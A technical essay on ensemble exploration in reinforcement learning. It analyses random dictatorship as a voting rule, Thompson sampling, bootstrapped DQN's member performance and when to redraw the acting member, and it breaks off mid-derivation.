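Random serial dictatorship chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each, and c and d with probability 1/12 each. Option c wins when Voter 1 comes first and Voter 4 second. Yet all four voters would be better off with an even lottery between a and b. The paper proves that, with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship that treats all voters alike and all options alike can rule out both profitable lies and lotteries like this one. This remains true even if a lie counts as profitable only when it would help the voter under every utility scale that fits their ranking. The problem is probably small for learned value estimates, because two reachable actions will rarely have exactly equal estimates.

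A more serious difficulty is that Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters can rank the options in any order. This is reasonable for the arms of a bandit, whose rewards can be unrelated. But policies for longer episodes share actions, which links their returns. Suppose a task has two steps, with actions L and R at the first and U and D at the second. Suppose also that the first action does not affect the second state. A member that prefers LU to RU must expect more reward from L than from R, so it also prefers LD to RD. Only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies are possible.

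Random dictatorship is not the only rule that works for these 8 rankings. Three members could instead vote on each action separately, with the majority deciding. This rule is strategyproof because a false vote can only make a member's less preferred action more likely to win. It is also ex post efficient. At least two of the three members support each winning action, so at least one member supports both winning actions and gets its favourite policy, which means no other policy can be better for everyone.

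Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found similar exceptions in a more general setting. They consider an AI system that answers many queries on behalf of people who disagree. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features of an answer. In this setting, a rule that holds a separate vote on each query is strategyproof and unanimous, as long as extra support for an answer never makes it less likely. Drawing a new person for each query gives each person the same expected utility as drawing one person for all queries.

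These results require that the answer to one query not affect which query comes next. In the bridge example it does, which is why separate lotteries there reward a false ballot. The findings of Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore show that linear preferences are not enough to make random dictatorship unique, but they do not show that separate votes are strategyproof in every reinforcement-learning task.

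The uniqueness result still holds for some restricted sets of preferences. *Random Social Choice Functions on Multidimensional Domains* (2023) covers separable preferences, where a voter's ranking of the choices in one component does not depend on the other components. For these preferences, the strategyproof and unanimous rules are the generalized random dictatorships, and requiring ex post efficiency leaves only the ordinary random dictatorships. The majority example shows that this can hold only if components have more than two choices.

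Keeping one dictator for the whole episode matters for efficiency, because separate dictators for different decisions can produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose one member wants the north route at low speed and cares mainly about speed, while another wants the south route at high speed and cares mainly about the route. Separate draws can result in the north route at high speed, although both members would prefer the south route at low speed. A single dictator prevents this, whether or not anyone has an incentive to lie.

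### Properties that need no theorem

Several properties of random dictatorship follow from its definition, so per-episode sampling has them too. If all the members have the same favourite policy, the agent always follows it. If they disagree, each member's influence is proportional to its weight.

How strongly a member prefers its favourite action does not affect the lottery's probabilities. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted members value going left at 0.5 and going right at 0.4, while the tenth values left at 0 and right at 100. The lottery still selects left with probability 0.9. An ensemble that averaged its members' estimates would get 0.45 for left and 10.36 for right, so it would always go right.

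Random dictatorship ignores how strong each member's preferences are, which protects the agent from a member with a wildly inflated estimate. But it also gives an accurate prediction of disaster no more weight than a slight preference, and it never selects a policy that every member ranks a close second.

### Thompson sampling as proportional representation

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (Garrabrant, 2022) derives Thompson sampling from a voting problem. Each voter is a hypothesis i about the environment, weighted by its posterior probability wᵢ. It votes for aᵢ, the action with the highest expected reward if the hypothesis is true. The agent must choose a probability p(a) for each action.

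One possibility is a plurality rule, which maximises the average probability that hypotheses give to their favourites:

Σᵢ wᵢ p(aᵢ).

The best choice is then to put all the probability on the action with the greatest total weight behind it. Thompson sampling results from replacing this arithmetic average with a geometric one, the product of the terms p(aᵢ) raised to the powers wᵢ. Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm:

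Σᵢ wᵢ log p(aᵢ).

Let W(a) be the total weight of the hypotheses that favour a. Adding a small amount δ to p(a) raises this sum by about δW(a)/p(a). If the ratio W(a)/p(a) were higher for one action than for another, moving probability towards the first would increase the sum. At the maximum the ratio must therefore be the same for every favoured action. Since both W and p add up to 1, the ratio is 1, and

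p(a) = W(a).

If every hypothesis has a different favourite, the geometric average is highest when each favourite's probability equals its hypothesis's weight (p = w). With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the average is about 0.51 when the probabilities match the weights, 0.50 for an even split, 0.37 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 if one favourite has no chance. Garrabrant describes the result as proportional representation. Maximising the geometric average gives the agent a reason to randomise, which an expected-utility agent never has.

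Garrabrant compares these rules with one that maximises expected reward across all the hypotheses. In the example, one hypothesis is almost correct but predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a certain action. To put numbers on this, suppose the action is really worth 1, the wolf hypothesis values it at −100, and both hypotheses value the safe alternative at 0.5.

| Weight of the wolf hypothesis | Expected-reward rule | Plurality rule | Thompson sampling |
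|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Avoids the action | Avoids the action | Takes it with probability 0.4 |
| 0.05 | Avoids the action | Takes the action | Takes it with probability 0.95 |

When the false hypothesis has a weight of 0.05, the action has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the expected-reward rule avoids it because of a single improbable threat. The plurality rule still takes the action, because a hypothesis counts only by its weight, however extreme its prediction. At a weight of 0.6, both rules avoid the action forever. The false hypothesis makes no other wrong predictions, so the agent never gets evidence that there are no wolves. Under Thompson sampling, the agent eventually takes the action and gets that evidence.

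Occasional random actions are a less reliable remedy. If the agent takes them at a fixed rate, it keeps making unnecessary mistakes. If the rate falls over time, the agent may miss a hypothesis that predicts wolves only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For example, if it explores on day t with probability 1/t, it will explore on only 2 of those days on average, even over an infinite future. Garrabrant sketches an argument that Thompson sampling's probability of taking the best action approaches 1, provided the true hypothesis starts with a positive probability.

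The example favours Thompson sampling partly because the wolves are not real. If they were, an agent that gave them a probability of 0.6 would still walk into them with probability 0.4, and what it learned would be useful only if it survived.

Garrabrant's agent chooses a new action each day and considers only that day's reward. The derivation therefore explains the probabilities of the draw but not why an agent should keep the member it has drawn for the whole episode. The same maximisation gives per-episode sampling if the options are whole policies and per-step mixing if they are the actions in one state.

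The result also depends on what counts as one voter. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the values of actions a, b and c. The first assigns them 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second assigns them 0, 0.9 and 1. If each hypothesis is a separate voter, the agent chooses a or c with probability 0.5 each. If the designer combines them into one voter that averages over the two, the values become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and the agent always chooses b. Garrabrant sees no general answer to where the boundaries between voters should lie. In bootstrapped DQN, the designer sets them by giving each head its own estimates and letting it choose alone.

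## Are members that learn from shared experience still separate voters?

Members that learn from shared experience keep separate estimates and can go on disagreeing, but their preferences do not develop independently. In bootstrapped DQN, every member trains on every dictator's episodes, so each draw affects how all the members later rank actions. Sharing can also leave each member worse at the task than an agent trained alone. In many games, the ensemble's advantage then comes from voting after training rather than from the random draws during training.

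### Voting when each decision changes the voters

Voting theory usually takes preferences as given, as Gibbard's theorem does. *Borda Aggregation Dynamics of Preference Orderings on Networks* (2026) describes the standard approach as a single step from individual rankings to an outcome, with no influence or persuasion.

Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, dropped the assumption that preferences stay fixed. Their main example is MoveOn, an online campaigning group whose members' preferences usually change once the group takes up a cause. In the model, each member's next ranking is random, with probabilities that depend on the member's current ranking and the option the group has just chosen. The group therefore faces a sequential decision problem in which the state is the full list of rankings and the action is the chosen option. Kulkarni and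 Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, used a similar model and identified the conditions under which its reward function is utilitarian.

Parkes and Procaccia note that the choices with the best long-run results may violate basic voting properties. In exploration, for example, an episode that every member expects to go badly may still be worthwhile, because its data can correct all their later estimates. But random dictatorship is ex post efficient, so it never selects a policy that every member ranks below the same alternative. That property is attractive when preferences are fixed, but during training it can prevent the agent from discovering that all its members are wrong.

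### How one episode changes every member

On Atari games, the loop runs as follows.

1. The dictator acts, and the system stores each step in a shared buffer of the latest million.
2. After every four actions, the system trains all the members on 32 stored steps taken at random.
3. The new estimates may change which action a member rates highest.
4. When the episode ends, the system draws again from members whose favourites may have changed.

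The order of the draws can therefore matter. Suppose the corridor has a reward of 0.5 at the top and 1 at the bottom, with no discounting. Members A and B start with these estimates.

| Member | Top | Bottom | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | Top |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | Bottom |

If the system draws A first, the agent goes up and finds 0.5. Once both members have learned this, B also prefers the top, and neither has a reason to visit the bottom. If the system draws B first, the agent finds 1 at the bottom, and A comes to prefer the bottom too. The first draw therefore decides which end both members prefer. If they settle on the top, only a random action or a change in their estimates would reveal the mistake.

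This happens because A and B disagree about facts. Shared experience would not bring them together if they disagreed about goals.

Training also continues during an episode, so the dictator's highest-valued action in a given state can change while it is in control. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often this happens in agents with a single value estimate. In a typical run of DQN on Atari, one training update changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of states. In Pong, the figure was still about 5% late in training, when the score had stopped improving.

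Per-episode sampling on Atari therefore commits the agent to one member, but that member's policy can change during the episode. A designer could keep the policy fixed by freezing a copy of the drawn member for the episode. Describing whole policies as options in a vote is exact only with such a copy, or after training has stopped.

### Single members against an agent trained alone

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, tested how sharing experience affects an ensemble's members. They trained bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games for 200 million frames each, and a similar ensemble on four MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated robots learn to move, for one million steps each. Both ensembles had ten members, each of which produced about a tenth of the data and learned from all of it.

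The baseline was a single agent that used the same basic algorithm, had the same network capacity as one member and learned from the same amount of data, but it had produced all that data itself. The ten members had completely separate networks, whereas the heads in the 2016 version shared their lower layers.

Lin and colleagues evaluated each trained ensemble in two ways:

- **Drawing:** the system draws one member for each test episode and follows it to the end, as in training.
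- **Voting:** in every state, each member votes for its favourite action and the system takes the action with the most votes, breaking ties at random. In the MuJoCo tasks, where actions are continuous quantities, the system averages the members' actions instead.

Both methods used the same trained members, and the system never voted during training. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from how the system combined the members at test time.

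When one randomly drawn member acted for each whole episode, the ensemble did worse than the single agent in most of the Atari games and in three of the four MuJoCo tasks. Voting raised the score in almost all the Atari games. Combining the members fully made up for their individual losses in many environments, including a walking task called Walker2d, but not in all. Lin and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem partly because they often reported only the combined score. Osband and colleagues' 2016 Atari scores, for example, came from a vote.

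### Why a vote can beat every voter

When one member is drawn at random to act for a whole episode, the expected score is the average of the members' scores, so it cannot exceed the best member's score. Voting on each action can produce a higher score than the best member's because the sequence of winning actions need not match any member's policy.

Suppose a game requires 20 correct choices between two actions, and each of three members makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. A randomly drawn member gets all 20 right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If the members' errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote gets all 20 right with probability 0.972²⁰, or about 0.57.

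The benefit of voting depends on the members making different mistakes. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) notes, for language models, that a vote cannot overturn an error most of the voters share. Voting also helps less when one member is much better than the rest. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of three-model ensembles of language models. This is consistent with the Atari results, where the vote beat a member drawn at random. A designer who can identify the best member in advance has less reason to use either voting or a random draw.

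### Isolating the cause

Lin and colleagues attribute the members' poor performance to learning mostly from other members' behaviour. The idea builds on *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained pairs of agents on the same data in the same order but let only one agent in each pair choose actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for the active one.

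The main reason was that errors went uncorrected. Suppose a member wrongly gives a high value to jumping off a ledge. If it were in control, it would jump, get a poor result and lower its estimate. If other members are in control and never jump there, they produce no data about jumping, so the error can persist. A neural network can also extend the error to similar situations. Ostrovski and colleagues found that a passive agent got worse even when it began as an exact copy of a successful agent and learned from that agent's behaviour.

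Each member of an ensemble controls some episodes, so it is not completely passive. To reproduce this partial control, Lin and colleagues ran a "10%-tandem" experiment with two agents that shared a buffer and trained on the same batches. The active agent controlled 90% of the episodes and the passive agent 10%. This is equivalent to an ensemble of ten in which nine members are identical. It falls between an ordinary single agent, which is equivalent to ten identical members, and bootstrapped DQN, which has ten different ones.

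The passive agent did much worse than the active one. Both had the same data, so its amount and variety could not explain the gap. On Atari, the gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and a drawn member of bootstrapped DQN, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. The gap narrowed when the passive agent acted in a larger share of the episodes. This is strong evidence that learning from other members' behaviour is enough to cause the loss, though other causes may also contribute.

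### Attempts to repair the members

Lin and colleagues tried several remedies, testing those for Atari on four games.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger replay buffer | Reduced the loss in two MuJoCo tasks, but did not do so consistently on Atari |
| Fewer members | Improved single members, but reduced the benefit of voting |
| Shared lower layers | Improved single members, but reduced the benefit of voting |
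| More training on a member's own episodes | Did not reduce the loss |
| A random part of the data for each member | Lowered performance |
| A new draw at every step | Did not reduce the loss |

It is surprising that extra training on a member's own episodes failed, because Ostrovski and colleagues had eliminated the passive agent's disadvantage by taking half its training data from its own behaviour. The results may differ because both agents in their experiment acted and filled separate buffers, while each ensemble member still produced only a tenth of the data. The extra training therefore mostly repeated the same limited experience.

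Lin and colleagues had more success with a method they call Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning, or CERL. Each member learns to predict the other members' values as well as its own, which gives its network more information about behaviour that it would not choose itself. Member i's prediction of member j's value for an action has the target

r + γQ_j⁻(s′, a_j),

where Q_j⁻ is member j's target network and a_j is the action that member j would choose in the next state. Only a member's prediction of its own values affects its choices. In voting terms, each voter learns what the others want but still casts its own ballot.

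CERL reduced the members' losses in both groups of tasks. In Humanoid, a MuJoCo task with a simulated human body, the gap between the single agent and a drawn member fell from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. CERL gave the best overall results in both groups when the system also combined the members at test time. It increased the size of the Atari networks by no more than 5%, and adding a similar number of parameters without CERL made almost no difference. But CERL barely helped when the members already shared their lower layers. It therefore depends on keeping separate networks, which takes a lot of computing resources for very large models.

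### What the lottery contributes

In most of the Atari games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, a randomly drawn member acting alone did significantly worse than that agent. The ensemble's advantage in those games came mainly from majority voting at test time, which is not random dictatorship, so a high score for bootstrapped DQN is weak evidence that random dictatorship works well after training.

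The lottery may still have helped by producing better training data, because different dictators visit different states. Lin and colleagues caution that this wider coverage may have real benefits that are hidden by the difficulty of learning from other members. Their results support this, since a drawn member of bootstrapped DQN did better than the passive agent in the 10%-tandem experiment, even though it had to learn from nine different members instead of one other agent. They conclude that the wider coverage was probably very helpful, but they did not measure its effect separately.

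An experiment by Osband and colleagues gives more direct evidence for the lottery. They used a chain of states where only a long series of moves to the right reaches the main reward. A version trained to follow the majority vote at every step failed to explore effectively, while per-episode sampling succeeded. If only one head in ten gives a high value to an untried action, that action will usually lose the vote, but the lottery gives that head control of one episode in ten on average. It can therefore make sense for the same system to use the lottery to gather data and a vote to act on the results.

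### How different should the members be?

If all the members choose the same action in every state they reach, the draw has no effect. Lin and colleagues measured the remaining disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the share of members that vote for action a. With ten members, H is 0 if they are unanimous and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two actions. Both sharing layers and using fewer members lowered this number.

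Members that disagree only about facts should come to agree once they have enough evidence. Agreement is harmful when it comes too early, as in the corridor example, where both members settle on the smaller reward. But shared data does not always produce agreement. After 100 million steps of training on identical data, Ostrovski and colleagues' active and passive agents still preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Osband and colleagues observed that their heads followed distinct policies but agreed at clearly crucial moments and differed mainly where the choice mattered less.

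Other systems need extra measures to keep their members different. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies and gives each training example a different random weight for each member. Removing these weights made the members less diverse, whereas Osband and colleagues found that similar random masks made little difference on Atari. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, MED-RL, which uses measures of economic inequality such as the Gini coefficient to stop the members' networks from becoming too similar.

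No direct replication or rebuttal of Lin and colleagues' study seems to have appeared by late 2026, but related research supports parts of it. *Unleashing the Potential of Data Sharing in Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that access to other members' experience could make even the worst member as good as the previous best. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding, because a member may learn more from everyone's data than from its own small share and still learn less than an agent that produced the same total amount itself.

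Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, studied robot-control systems in which one leader policy learns from its own data and several followers' data. The leader weights each follower's action by how much more or less likely the leader would have been to take it than the follower was. If the policies are very different, a few actions get most of the weight and the leader learns little from the rest. For example, four samples with equal weights count as four, but with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 they count as 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9.

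Shitanda and colleagues therefore limited how far the followers could move from the leader and rewarded them for behaving differently enough to be told apart. This improved learning speed and final performance over earlier methods. Their system has a permanent leader and uses a different learning algorithm, so it does not test drawing a policy at random for each episode. It does support the view that members can be too different to learn well from one another or too similar to be useful.

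## What goes wrong when the member is redrawn before the episode ends?

If an agent redraws its member before the episode ends, it may start one member's plan, switch to another's and finish neither. In tasks that need many consistent moves in a row, redrawing at every step makes success exponentially unlikely. Redrawing that often does no harm in some other tasks, and keeping the same member for too long also has a drawback.

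### Wandering in a corridor

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, N steps from each end, and the episode lasts N steps. Member L always goes left and Member R always goes right. Each has a weight of 0.5.

Under per-episode sampling, the agent walks straight to one end, so it always reaches an end. Under per-step mixing, it reaches an end only if all N draws select the same member, which has probability

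2 × (1/2)^N = 2^(1−N).

For N = 3, there are eight possible sequences of draws. The agent reaches an end only with LLL or RRR, so its probability of reaching one is 1/4. The other six sequences leave it one step from where it started. For N = 12, the probability of reaching an end is 1/2048, and the agent finishes within two steps of its starting point 61% of the time.

Even if R has a weight of 0.9, the agent reaches an end in only 28% of episodes when N = 12. Removing the time limit lets the agent reach an end, but with equal weights this takes N² steps on average, or 144 steps instead of 12.

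This behaviour is worse for both members than per-episode sampling. Suppose they have different goals, so that L receives a reward of 1 at the left end and R receives a reward of 1 at the right end. With N = 12, each member's expected reward is 0.5 under per-episode sampling and 1/4096 under per-step mixing. If they disagree about facts instead, the agent could find out which member is right by visiting either end, but it learns nothing by wandering around the middle.

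The agent wanders because each member's action values are calculated as if that member will stay in control. At the start, R's value for a step to the right is 1, on the assumption that R will also choose the other eleven steps. Under per-step mixing, the probability that those eleven steps follow is 1/2048. A per-step lottery could avoid the wandering only if its weights changed from state to state.

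Russo and colleagues simulated a corridor in which the agent knew everything except which end held the reward. When the agent drew one policy per episode, it learned the best policy in a single episode, because visiting either end showed where the reward was. When it drew a new policy at every step, it moved at random until it reached an end, and the number of episodes this took grew exponentially with the corridor's length.

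In a repeat of the test, the agent also had to learn how its moves worked and what reward each state gave. The gap narrowed, since the agent could now learn something useful from single steps near the start. Drawing once per episode was still better, and its advantage grew with the corridor's length.

### The 2016 chain experiment

Osband and colleagues tested the same effect with neural networks in the chain task from the previous section. The chain had N states, with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right end. The agent started in the second state from the left. Each episode lasted N + 9 steps, so an agent that went straight to the right end could collect the large reward repeatedly, for a maximum total of 10.

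They compared four methods:

- bootstrapped DQN
- a version that draws a new head at every step
- a version that follows the majority vote of the heads at every step
- ordinary DQN.

Each method ran for 2,000 episodes on each chain length, with three random seeds. A method had learned the task once it had completed 100 episodes with the maximum total of 10.

For comparison, the researchers gave a lower bound on the expected learning time of any method that does not plan its exploration over several steps:

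99 + 2^(N−11) episodes.

The exponential term reflects how long such a method takes to find the large reward, and the 99 accounts for the remaining successful episodes. The bound is 611 episodes for N = 20. For N = 22 it is 2,147, which is more than the experiment allowed, and for N = 30 it is about 524,000.

Only bootstrapped DQN coped with long chains. Redrawing at every step and majority voting both failed, even though they used the same network architecture.

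Voting prevents exploration from starting, because a head that is alone in favouring an action is outvoted, while redrawing at every step interrupts exploration after it has started. If only one head in ten ever favours going right and the reward is ten moves away, per-step redrawing must select that head ten times in a row, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

Keeping one member for the whole episode also helps when actions have random outcomes. In another chain, a move to the right succeeded only half the time and otherwise took the agent left. Bootstrapped DQN did about as well there as PSRL, the posterior sampling method described earlier, even though only PSRL had an exact description of the states.

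Osband and colleagues designed these chains to require persistence, so the results do not show how much redrawing would hurt in an ordinary task. They point out that in many Atari games, small rewards always indicate part of the best policy. An agent in such a game can improve gradually, and occasional random actions work well. Redrawing should do the most damage where a long series of moves brings neither reward nor information until the end.

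### When redrawing does no harm

In a bandit, every episode is a single decision, so drawing a member at each step is the same as drawing one per episode. Redrawing also changes nothing if the members agree in every state the agent reaches.

Members that choose different actions can still be safe to mix if they are all optimal for the same reward. Suppose the agent discounts future rewards and each member's policy is optimal from every state. Each member then takes only actions with the highest possible value. A policy that redraws the member at every step also takes only those actions, so it is optimal too.

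Per-step mixing can do badly even when every member is optimal from the starting state. If the corridor has a reward of 1 at both ends, L and R are equally good at the start. But once the agent has taken a step to the right, it no longer has time to reach the left end, so L becomes a bad policy. Per-step mixing still earns the reward with probability only 2^(1−N).

A related theorem covers tasks that never end, where the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. In *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner proved that an agent in such a task can switch freely among optimal policies if the process is unichain. Ortner uses "unichain" to mean that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whichever deterministic policy it follows, but other authors often use the word for a weaker condition.

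The proof begins with two optimal policies that differ in two states. Two more policies combine them, each taking one original's action in the first state and the other original's action in the second. Ortner shows that if both originals are at least as good as both combinations, then all four are equally good. Since the originals are optimal, the combinations must be too. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of states.

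If two policies differ in only one state and the agent picks randomly between their actions in that state, its average reward is a weighted average of theirs. The mixture is therefore optimal if both policies are.

An example based on one of Ortner's shows why the agent must be able to reach every state. A robot has two charging stations. At either one it can stay and earn 1, or leave, earn 0 and arrive at one of the two stations with equal probability. Member A stays at the first station and leaves the second, and Member B does the opposite. Under either member, the robot soon reaches the station where that member stays and then earns 1 at every step, so both members have the best possible long-run average. Under per-step mixing with equal weights, the robot leaves either station half the time, and its average falls to 0.5.

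The theorem does not apply here because a robot that follows A from the first station never reaches the second. The example also depends on ignoring short delays. If the robot discounted future rewards, leaving a station would lower its return, and neither member would be optimal from every state.

Ortner's practical concern was that a learning algorithm may switch irregularly among several optimal policies when it recalculates its policy from time to time. The theorem guarantees that this switching does not reduce the algorithm's average reward. Ortner concludes that in these processes an optimal action is optimal in any context, whatever the agent does next. In the corridor, by contrast, a step to the right helps only if more of them follow.

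Disagreement during learning is rarely this harmless. The heads of bootstrapped DQN differ because some of their estimates are wrong, so not all of them are optimal.

### How long must a draw last?

An agent can also keep each draw for several steps without keeping it for the whole episode. In the corridor, suppose it holds each draw for m steps, where m divides N. It then makes N/m draws, which must all select the same member, so it reaches an end with probability

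2^(1−N/m).

For N = 12, the results are as follows.

| Steps per draw (m) | Draws per episode | Probability of reaching an end | Average number of episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1/2048 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/32 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holding each draw for two steps makes success 64 times as likely. But the probability depends on the ratio N/m, so the holding time has to suit the distance to the nearest useful result. Holding each draw for twelve steps guarantees success in a corridor with N = 12, but with N = 120 the probability falls to 1/512.

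The end of an episode is a convenient time to redraw, because the reset ends any plan the agent was following. Tasks without episodes have no such point, so the designer must choose when to redraw. Strens suggested keeping each draw for a time related to how far ahead the agent needs to plan, and later researchers turned this suggestion into precise rules.

### Redrawing in tasks without episodes

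Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, used two stopping rules. The agent works like PSRL, but it draws a new model as soon as either condition holds:

- it has kept the current draw for longer than it kept the previous one
- it has taken some action in some state more than twice as many times as it had when it made the current draw.

If only the first rule applied, the agent would keep its draws for 2 steps, then 3, then 4, and so on. The visit rule shortens these periods when the agent has collected a lot of new data about some part of the environment. With S states, A actions and T steps, the agent makes at most √(2SAT log T) draws. For 6 states and 2 actions, the limit is about 5,300 draws in 100,000 steps, or one every 19 steps on average. Over ten million steps, the average is at least 160 steps per draw.

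Ouyang and colleagues proved that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most HS√(AT), where H bounds how much the starting state can affect the agent's long-run total. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the algorithm to environments with infinitely many states.

The visit rule can make the agent redraw in unfamiliar territory, where it most needs to persist. The first time the agent takes an action in a state, the visit count for that pair goes from zero to one. This is more than double the old count, so the agent redraws immediately. In a new corridor, it would redraw after every step. In a small environment, this can happen only a limited number of times, because the count for each state-action pair must double before it triggers the rule again.

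The problem may never go away in a large environment. Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) object in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* that an agent in a complex environment may rarely see the same state twice, which makes visit counts useless as well as hard to store. If almost every screen of a video game is new, the visit rule would make the agent redraw at almost every step.

Their alternative is to make a new draw with probability 1 − γ at each step and otherwise keep the current one. With γ = 0.99, a draw lasts 100 steps on average. The agent also uses γ as its discount factor when it plans, because the probability that the current draw is still in use k steps from now is γᵏ, which is exactly the weight that discounting gives to a reward k steps away. The discounted return that the policy maximises therefore equals the expected total reward before the next redraw.

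In the corridor, the direction now changes only if the agent redraws and selects the other member, which has probability (1 − γ)/2 at each step. The probability of reaching an end in N steps is therefore

((1 + γ)/2)^(N−1).

With N = 12, this probability is 95% for γ = 0.99 and 57% for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0, the member is redrawn at every step and the probability is 1/2048, as before. With N = 1,000, the probability is less than 1% even for γ = 0.99.

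A fixed γ also limits performance in the long run, since the agent never plans much further than 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Xu and colleagues therefore set

γ = 1 − √(SA/T).

With 6 states and 2 actions, a draw then lasts about 91 steps on average if T is 100,000 and about 913 if T is ten million. If the designer does not know T, the agent can raise γ each time its total running time doubles. The resulting regret bound has the same form as Ouyang and colleagues' bound but uses a slightly different measure in place of H.

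Xu and colleagues compared the two rules on RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a small reward at the left end and a reward 200 times as large at the right end. Over 50 runs, random redrawing did about as well as the stopping rules and much better than an algorithm that doubled the holding time after each draw.

They also adapted bootstrapped DQN to a version of the task without resets, replacing the head in control with probability 0.01 at each step. Its average loss per step fell as it learned, while the loss of an ordinary DQN agent that took random actions 10% of the time did not. This suggests that bootstrapped DQN does not need real episodes, as long as each head stays in control long enough.

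*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) covers a much wider class of tasks, including ones where the agent cannot see the full state. The agent keeps each draw for one effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards have less than a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a constant discount factor γ, this is the smallest k for which γᵏ < ε. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 230 steps if ε is 0.1 and 459 steps if ε is 0.01. The agent reduces ε towards zero, so with a constant discount factor it keeps its draws for longer and longer.

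Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, provided the true environment is on the agent's list of hypotheses, which can be infinite. An earlier proof by other researchers allowed a new draw at every step, but it required a finite list and strong assumptions about how the evidence accumulates and how similar the environments are. Redrawing at every step can therefore succeed eventually in some environments, but holding each draw for a full horizon works under much weaker conditions.

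The result gives no rate at which the gap shrinks. It also measures the gap against the best possible value from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap may still count as optimal. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues also had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Evidence that arrives during an episode

The longer an agent keeps a member, the longer it may ignore what it has learned. Suppose the corridor has N = 12 and a reward only at the left end. The agent does not know which end has the reward, and reaching an end does not finish the episode. It has 36 steps and draws Member R. After 12 steps, it reaches the right end and finds nothing. It now has enough evidence to know that the reward is on the left, and the remaining 24 steps are exactly enough to walk there. If it keeps following R, it spends them pushing against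 the wall.

In this case, the agent loses the reward of one episode and can go left in the next. The loss is small if episodes are short and mistakes do little harm, but it could be serious for a robot that runs for hours between resets.

The rules for tasks without episodes differ in how quickly they respond to such a discovery. Ouyang and colleagues' agent updates its beliefs after every step but changes its policy only when it redraws. Its visit rule would trigger a redraw the first time it pushed against an unfamiliar wall. Xu and colleagues' agent redraws regardless of what it has seen, so with γ = 0.99 it would wait 100 steps on average. Under the effective-horizon rule, with the same γ and ε = 0.01, the wait could be up to 459 steps.

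Bootstrapped DQN can in principle respond sooner, because it keeps training during an episode. On Atari, however, each training update samples only a tiny part of the replay buffer at random. When the buffer is full, a new step has only about a 0.8% chance of being used in training within the next 1,000 actions, so most discoveries are unlikely to affect the dictator's choices right away.

DP-DQN cannot use what it learns in an episode until the next one, because Vashishtha froze its network while it acted. Its good results on DeepSea, which rewards commitment, do not show whether this delay does any harm, because nothing an agent learns after a mistake in DeepSea can help it in the same episode.

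The agent could instead redraw only when the evidence contradicts the current member. In the corridor, it would follow R until it found the right end empty and then turn around. None of the three rules tests directly for such a contradiction, since they depend on visit counts, random chance and a fixed number of steps. DP-DQN measures its prediction errors but does not use them to decide when to redraw.

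Such a rule would be harder to apply in a noisy environment, where even a correct member sometimes makes a bad prediction. If the agent redrew after every surprise, it would start to wander again. It could also pay for moves and then reverse them, which would leave it open to exploitation. If it waited for overwhelming evidence before redrawing, it would behave much like an agent that keeps one member for the whole episode.

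## Can one policy reproduce the lottery without drawing a member?

A single Markov policy can take each action in each state as often as the lottery does, as long as it gives the members different weights in different states. Per-step mixing fails because it uses the same weights in every state. Matching how often the lottery produces each complete path usually requires a policy whose choices also depend on its earlier actions.

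### Weights that change from state to state

In the corridor, per-step mixing gives Member L, which always goes left, half the influence even when the agent is five steps to the right of its starting point. Under per-episode sampling, only Member R can take the agent there, so a policy that copies the lottery should give L no influence at that position.

A better rule weights each member by how often it visits the current state. Let dᵢ(s) be the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, that member i makes to state s when it acts for the whole episode. Member i then takes action a in that state dᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) times on average. Averaged over the draw, the lottery visits s Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s) times and takes action a there Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ(s)πᵢ(a|s) times. The ratio of these two numbers gives the matching policy:

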